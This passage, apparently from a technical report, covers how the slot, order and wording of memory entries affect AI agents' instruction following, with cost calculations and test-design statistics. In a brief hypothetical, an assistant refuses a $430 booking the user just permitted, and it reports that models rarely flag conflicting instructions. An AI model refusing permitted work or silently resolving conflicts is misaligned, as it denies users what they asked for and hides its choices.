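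In real projects, compliance also seems to depend heavily on the individual instruction. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, linked 621 versions of instruction files to 6,541 changes that agents had made in 268 projects, and used scripts to check whether the changes followed the instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed most instructions either consistently or never. This split varied with the type of instruction and the agent, so an average compliance rate is a poor guide to whether agents will follow a particular instruction.

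### System, user and tool messages

Software divides a chat model's context into messages and uses special tokens to mark each one's role. The system message holds the system prompt, user messages hold what the person writes, and tool messages hold the results of tool calls, such as a list of flights. A memory can go in any of these slots, and moving it usually changes its role, position and introductory label together.

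In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond differently when facts about the user appear in the system message rather than in a user message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of an unjust status quo when the system message identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user message did. Across six models, descriptions of social groups generally varied more with the user's identity when the system message stated it.

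However, the two versions didn't contain the same text. The user message contained only "I am" followed by the identity. The system message also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could explain much of the difference, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the message slot.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used identical text. He gave five models 160 rules for a short essay, such as words to include or avoid. The rules came before the request in both versions, either in the system message or in the user message, so their order stayed the same. Putting them in the user message changed the share of rules that the models followed by these amounts:

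| Model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 |

Each result comes from 80 essays per slot. Eliav appears to have calculated the margins of error as if each rule were a separate test, but one bad essay can break many rules at once, so the 1.8-point difference may be due to chance. The larger changes in opposite directions still suggest that neither slot is best for every model. A list of 160 rules is far longer than most agents' memories. Eliav's preprint hasn't been peer reviewed.

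### Conflicts between slots

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated role from position and label. Their scenarios contain instructions that no reply can follow together. For example, a user might ask for field names in one style while a saved note from an earlier session asks for another. They ran 14 open-weight models, most with thinking both off and on, for a total of 26 configurations. The percentages below count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

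The table shows two of their tests for the largest model in each family, with thinking on. The first two columns give the share of replies that followed whichever instruction came first, the user's or the saved note's. The last column covers tasks that required a tool call or a file write, and shows the change in how often a developer's policy prevailed when the policy moved from a labelled user message to the system message, or its equivalent in gpt-oss.

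| Model | First wins, same message | First wins, separate messages | Policy moved to system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 72.4% | 30.0% | −6.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 84.5% | 36.3% | −12.1 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.1% | 53.2% | −14.2 points |

In both Qwen models, splitting one message into two reversed which instruction usually won, although the words and their order were the same. The first instruction lost 20 to 61 points in each of the 26 configurations.

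In every configuration, the policy took precedence less often in the system message than in the user message, as the last column shows. This result is more surprising, because developers generally expect the system message to have the most authority. The role may not be the cause, because these chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message. The policy was therefore beside those descriptions in the system message but after them in the user message. The drop disappeared in tasks about output format, which had no such tools. In those tasks, the developer slot helped by 11 to 14 points for the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank developer messages above user messages.

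These results concern direct conflicts between short instructions, and they don't include the proprietary models behind most commercial agents. With the models tested, someone who knew every instruction would still often have been wrong about which one a reply would follow. Even predictions based on the observed results for each combination and order of slots were right for only 44% to 70% of replies. Users also got little warning, since at most 2.9% of replies in any configuration mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, judging by a keyword search.

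Evidence about tool messages is thinner and mixed. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, moved an instruction about how to carry out a task between slots in 192 sessions with older models. Compliance was 26% in the tool slot, compared with 55%, but the slot explained only about 9% of the variation. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a coding agent that attaches its memory to the latest tool result, because this was steadier in a pilot than a separate user message. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes another agent that inserts short reminders just before decisions, and reports better compliance with user messages than with system messages. Neither design report gives figures to support its choice.

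### How cost can decide the slot

A developer may also choose the slot to avoid repeated processing, a reason unrelated to the model's behaviour. Before a model replies, it has to process the whole prompt, including the conversation so far. Providers can cache the results and reuse them for the next request, but only up to the first token that differs. If the developer puts new memory text in the system message at every turn, the model has to reprocess the entire conversation that follows it each time.

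Zep's *Agent memory placement can cut your token bill up to 2x* recommends putting the memory in a final message after the conversation, so that the earlier text stays the same from one turn to the next and the cache still works. Zep, which sells memory software, usually presents the memory as the result of a tool that the agent never called.

Zep puts the price of Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 per million tokens of new input and $0.50 per million tokens read from the cache. Suppose the invented travel assistant has 2,000 tokens of fixed instructions, 1,000 tokens of memory and 50,000 tokens of conversation. The input for one turn costs about 25.6 cents if new memory goes between the instructions and the conversation, and 3.1 cents if it goes at the end. These figures leave out the user's latest message, the reply and a surcharge for writing to the cache.

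Zep measured smaller savings, partly because its totals include the short early turns of each conversation. Moving the memory to the end cut the cost of conversations of 18, 36 and 54 turns by factors of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9. Zep used scripted replies to make the two versions match exactly, so the experiment couldn't show whether the move would change the assistant's behavior.

A file that the agent loads once, such as CLAUDE.md, doesn't cause this problem as long as its text stays the same during the session. Developers who use caching therefore have a reason to put fixed files at the start and memories that change with each request at the end.

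Moving the memory within the prompt doesn't change the store, but it can change whether the memory comes before or after the user's latest message. Suppose the travel assistant's store has the $400 flight limit, and the user writes, "Up to $450 is fine this time." The user's exception comes after the limit if the memory is in the system message, but before it if the memory is at the end. In the second case, a model that favours later messages might refuse to book the $430 nonstop, even though the user has just allowed it.

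Zep's method also replaces the memory block at every turn, so the conversation keeps the assistant's earlier replies but not the memories that were in the prompt when it wrote them. If the assistant turned down the nonstop because of the limit and retrieval then returned different notes, the next prompt would contain the refusal but not the note that led to it.

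## Testing what a memory does and making its effect steadier

A developer can measure a memory's effect by running the same agent many times with and without it. In one recent test of this kind, short notes about a user often changed an agent's behaviour in the direction their content suggested. But most entries that another agent received while fixing software had no visible influence on its work. Showing entries in a fixed order makes an agent more consistent but can also make it wrong more often.

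### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the developer of the invented travel assistant wants to know whether listing the $400 limit last instead of first changes how often the assistant asks before booking. A fair test has five steps:

1. Fix the entries, the model, the request and the search results, and save the full text of every prompt.
2. Change one thing only, here the order of the list.
3. Choose the outcome in advance, here whether the assistant asks.
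4. Run each identical prompt many times to measure sampling noise, and mix the versions together, so that a change the provider makes to the model partway through doesn't affect only one of them.
5. Add a prompt with no memory and another with an irrelevant note. These show whether the memory has any effect, and whether its content matters or just its presence.

The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the difference the developer wants to detect. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, each version needs about

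n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 50% and 60%, n is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the developer should plan for about 390 runs per version. Telling 60% from 90% takes only about 30 runs, but telling 88% from 90% takes about 3,800.

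Testing more versions raises the risk of a false alarm. Three notes have six possible orders, which gives 15 pairs to compare. If order made no difference, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 54% of the time. The risk is lower here because the pairs overlap, but it is still far above 5%. Holm's correction lowers it by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. To detect a 10-point difference at the strictest threshold, the developer would need about 700 runs per order, or 4,200 in total.

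All these runs would still cover only one request, and a claim about requests in general needs many different ones. Goyal and Ray followed this rule in their study of memory across model upgrades, counting each simulated history as one data point although it came with 160 questions. They first ran 12 pilot histories to see how much the results varied, and estimated that they would need 248 to detect a 5-point effect. This led them to discover that their notes kept only 46% of the necessary evidence. After they fixed this, 48 histories were enough.

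### Notes that changed an agent's citations

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, used a similar design to test how notes about a user affect the sources an agent cites. Three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the agent's search tool always returned the same ten articles. Nine were split evenly among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory.

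Each model answered each question ten times without memory and ten times with each of nine short notes, a total of 3,000 runs. Hagar shuffled the articles between repetitions but used the same shuffles for every note, so each run with a note had a matching run without one. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, he randomly swapped the labels within these pairs 100,000 times and counted how often the swapped data gave a difference as large as the real one.

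The table shows the changes averaged over the six models. The balance score is the number of right-leaning publishers among the first three citations minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number of citations counted.

| Note about the user | Outcome | Change from no memory | Change from houseplant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a named left-leaning publisher | That publisher in the first three citations | +33.0 points | +35.7 points |
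| Likes a named centrist publisher | Same | +32.7 points | +35.0 points |
| Likes a named right-leaning publisher | Same | +39.0 points | +36.7 points |
| Identifies as a Republican | Balance score | +0.125 | +0.110 |
| Identifies as a Democrat | Balance score | −0.035 | −0.052 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Balance score | +0.123 | +0.115 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Cites the false or conspiratorial article | +6.3 points | +6.3 points |

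A change of 0.125 in the balance score is equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. After Holm's correction, every change from the no-memory condition was significant except the one for the Democrat note.

The irrelevant note, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk", had no detectable effect on any outcome when averaged over the six models. But with this note, Claude Opus 5.5's citations shifted to the right, and Claude Fable 5.1 cited the right-leaning publishers 20 points more often. These could easily be false alarms, because six models and five outcomes make 30 comparisons, and chance alone would make one or two of them look significant at the 5% level.

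A reader could have predicted the direction of the publisher notes' effect from the notes alone. The effect went in the expected direction for all 18 combinations of model and publisher type, although the 12-point gain for Opus 5.5 with left-leaning publishers was not significant. The size of the effect was harder to predict. The other gains ranged from 14 to 54 points, partly because the Claude models already cited about seven of the ten articles, so they mostly moved the preferred publisher up the list. The GPT models cited about three and often added a publisher they would otherwise have left out.

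The effects of the less direct notes were harder to predict. Hagar included "The user works as a college professor" and "The user works as a real estate broker" because these jobs lean Democratic and Republican in the US, but neither note had a significant effect on the balance score. The note about distrust raised the share of Opus 5.5's answers that cited the false or conspiratorial articles from 24% to 54%. Claude Sonnet 5.5's share fell slightly, and the three GPT models never cited these articles with or without the note. The count includes answers that criticised a claim, so a citation doesn't mean that the model endorsed the claim.

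Hagar used only one wording for each note, and the software put every note in memory tags in a hidden message just before the question. The study therefore shows that a note's content can change behaviour when the presentation stays the same, but not whether the effect would persist if the presentation changed. Each prompt also contained only one note, so no other note could interfere with its effect. The confidence intervals come from repeated runs of the same five questions, so they don't measure how much the effects would vary on other questions.

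### Testing several phrasings at once

A developer who wants a result that holds for more than one phrasing has to test several, which requires a different statistical analysis. Helm and Priebe (2026) demonstrate this in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. They had language models play invented shoppers and say whether they would buy a product after reading a customer's remark about sneakers or boots. Each remark came in many paraphrases.

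As a check, they divided 50 paraphrases of the sneaker remark into two groups and compared the groups with each other. Both groups expressed the same remark, so any significant difference was a false alarm. The sign test, a standard method, counts how many shoppers favour each side of the comparison and treats every shopper as independent evidence. With 50 shoppers, five paraphrases per side and five repeats, it gave false alarms in 44% to 65% of trials on four Mistral models, when the rate should have been 5%. A paraphrase tends to push many shoppers in the same direction, so 50 shoppers who read the same few paraphrases provide much less evidence than 50 independent shoppers would.

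Helm and Priebe's own test treats each paraphrase as the unit of evidence. Suppose the travel assistant's developer writes the spending limit in M different ways and tries each one first and last in the list, over several requests. Let dⱼ be the difference in how often the assistant asks for paraphrase j, averaged over the requests and repeats. The overall difference is

T = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_M) / M.

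If the limit's place in the list has no effect, swapping the labels "first" and "last" for one paraphrase only changes the sign of its dⱼ. The test therefore flips the signs at random many times and recalculates T each time. The p-value is the share of the recalculated values that are at least as far from zero as the real T. On the Mistral models, this test gave false alarms in 2% to 7% of the trials described above.

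The test needs at least six paraphrases to reach the 5% level. If five paraphrases give differences of 12, 8, 15, 3 and 10 points, T is 9.6. There are 32 patterns of signs, and only two, all plus and all minus, give a value that far from zero. The p-value is then 2/32, or 6.25%, even though all five differences are positive. Helm and Priebe claim that with enough shoppers their test will detect a real effect for any number of paraphrases, but this can't be true for five or fewer at the 5% level. Their program samples sign patterns instead of listing them all, which probably explains why it sometimes reported significance with five.

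For a fixed number of calls, adding paraphrases also helps more than adding repeats. With 50 shoppers and the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, the test detected the difference between sneakers and boots 49% of the time using 20 repeats of five paraphrases, and every time using five repeats of 20 paraphrases.

### Tracing an entry to an action

A change in the agent's success rate shows that memory had an effect, but not which entry caused it. The rate can also stay the same when some entries help and others do harm. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) developed MemUse, a method that searches the record of an agent's work for the influence of each memory entry.

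They tested it on a coding agent that used GPT-6 Luna to fix 500 real software problems. The agent attempted each problem four times with each of four memory setups, for a total of 8,000 attempts. It solved between 72.7% and 73.4% of the problems with memory and 73.0% without, so memory had no visible effect on the success rate.

For each entry, MemUse collects the exact text the model received, the rest of the prompt, and the agent's later steps. A language model then judges whether the entry was relevant, accurate and new, whether the agent acted on it, and whether this helped. A separate program rejects the judgment if the judge hasn't read the required evidence.

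It is hard to distinguish use from coincidence. In an example from the judge's instructions, an entry that appears at step 6 advises a delay between attempts to fetch data. At step 7, the agent adds the delay without mentioning the entry. The right verdict depends on what the agent did at step 4:

| Agent's action at step 4 | Influence of the entry |
|---|---|
| Planned to add a delay | None, because the earlier plan explains the edit |
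| Asked whether a delay was needed | Undetermined |
| Displayed the code without mentioning a delay | The agent acted on the entry |

Xu and colleagues found that 72% to 99% of the entries in an average delivery were irrelevant, depending on the setup. The agent also left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused. Many of the unused entries were new to the agent, so repetition only partly explains why it didn't use them. Of the 714 entries that the agent acted on, 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 made no difference. The judge couldn't determine the effect of the other 213.

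Helpful entries rarely changed the final result. About two-thirds of the attempts with helpful entries were on problems the agent had solved in all four runs without memory, and another 23% still failed. Five of the 16 attempts with harmful entries succeeded.

Checking entries for accuracy would have missed most of the 16 harmful ones. The available evidence contradicted only three of them, and five others were irrelevant advice that the agent followed anyway. In one case, the agent followed a saved procedure for a different bug and went to the wrong part of a program before recovering. Ten entries helped even though the evidence contradicted them. For example, testing a wrong fix revealed the real cause.

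MemUse can't prove that an entry had no effect. A verdict of "none" means only that the judge found no sign of influence, and an entry might make an agent slightly more cautious without any visible sign. Nobody has measured how often the judge agrees with human readers. Still, the small number of influential entries is consistent with the unchanged success rates. When two runs without memory were compared, each solved about 18 problems that the other didn't, and adding memory changed the results by about the same amount.

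### Using the same store with another model

Some test results carry over to a new reader model better than others. Goyal and Ray had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each write memories of the same histories, then had both models answer questions from every store of memories. Comparing the two models' answers from the same store shows the effect of changing only the reader.

| Stored memory | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
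|---|---|---|
| Notes written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed fields filled in by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed fields filled in by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Full history | 71.2% | 91.1% |

The two readers' scores were about the same on Qwen's notes and fairly close on Llama's. This seems to be mainly because the notes left out many of the answers, which limited both readers equally. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the errors with notes to information lost when the notes were written. When they had one model rewrite the other's notes in its own style, accuracy fell slightly, which also suggests that the main problem was missing content rather than unfamiliar phrasing.

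When the store contained more of the necessary information, the choice of reader mattered more. With fixed fields, Qwen scored 14 points higher than Llama regardless of which model had filled them in. A developer who tested that store with Qwen would have overestimated how well Llama could use it.

These were small models answering factual questions, and answers to individual questions can differ even when the averages are similar. Results about decisions may carry over less well between models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 reacted in opposite ways to the verb in a note. In Helm and Priebe's survey, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model preferred sneakers, while a Qwen model of the same size preferred boots.

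Repeating the full test after every upgrade is expensive, so Goyal and Ray tried using each history's results on 20 questions to predict its score on the other 140. These predictions were off by about 10 points on average. The shorter test is accurate enough to catch a badly failed upgrade, but it could easily miss a 10-point drop.

### Fixed orders, several orders and training

The easiest way to make behaviour steadier is to sort the chosen entries by a fixed rule, such as date or identifier, before building the prompt, so that the same set of entries always produces the same text. This takes a few lines of code and no extra calls to the model. In the RoutePrism experiment, using one fixed order made the memory program keep the same records whatever order they arrived in, although it still discarded most of the history. A fixed display order also can't keep every entry in the same place,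 because a new note at the top moves all the others down.

Alternatively, the software can show the model the entries in several orders and combine the answers. Helm and Priebe point out that a prompt with two options needs both orders, which doubles the number of calls. Trying every order of ten entries would be impractical, but if the software moves the last entry to the front each time, ten orders put every entry in every place once. That still takes ten times as many calls. The agent also has to compare the answers before it acts, because it can't average the results of actions such as booking a flight.

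Combining answers across orders removes the effect of order but keeps the model's general tendency. Suppose the travel assistant should ask before booking. If it asks in 90% of runs with one order and 40% with the other, the average is 65%, and software that follows the majority over many runs will almost always ask. If the rates are 60% and 20%, the average is 40%, and the software will almost always fail to ask. Even then, it could treat the difference between the two orders as a warning and ask the user.

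Training can make a model less sensitive to position. An, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, suspected that ordinary training teaches models to expect important text at the start and end of the context, partly because the system message usually comes first. They created FILM-7B by training a version of Mistral-7B on about 1.4 million questions about long texts, with the relevant passages in random places. The table shows the gap in scores between positions, in percentage points, for the original model and FILM-7B on texts about 32,000 tokens long.

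| Task | Mistral-7B | FILM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sentence among scientific abstracts | 32.1 | 6.1 |
| Name the function that contains a line of code | 59.5 | 18.7 |
| Look up an item in a database | 77.0 | 16.8 |

The average gap fell from 56.2 points to 13.9, and the model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. An and colleagues changed the training and not the architecture, so their result supports the view that training data causes part of the position effect. The training took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 300 days, and only someone who can change the model's weights can do it. All three tasks were lookups, so they don't show whether the training would help an agent apply a spending limit that nobody has asked about.

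Most developers who rent a model can't retrain it. They can switch on thinking mode, which made results more even across positions in some tests but less steady when document format changed. To reduce the effect of wording, they can store the user's own words beside each note, though this helped some models more than others.

### Consistent but wrong

The earlier example has an old and a current flight limit, both without dates. In 80% of runs, the assistant follows whichever limit comes last. The table shows how often two runs would follow the same limit, and how often a single run would follow the current one.

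| How the software shows the limits | Two runs agree | Follows the current limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random order each time | 50% | 50% |
| Always newest first | 68% | 20% |
| Always newest last | 68% | 80% |
| Current limit only | 100% | 100% |

The last row assumes that the assistant always follows a limit when it sees only one. The two fixed orders are equally consistent, because two runs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 in either case. But always putting the newest limit first makes the assistant wrong more often than choosing the order at random. If the software also made the model always choose its most probable answer, every run would follow the old limit.

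A test that measures only consistency would therefore give the best and worst fixed orders the same score. To choose between them, the developer has to decide in advance which action is right and count how often the assistant takes it.

In the *Delivered, Not Used* experiment, two advice cards based on past software repairs harmed the task every time the agent acted on either one. They accounted for seven of the 16 harmful entries. A steadier order or a better position might have led the agent to follow them more often, so the developer would do better to correct or delete them.
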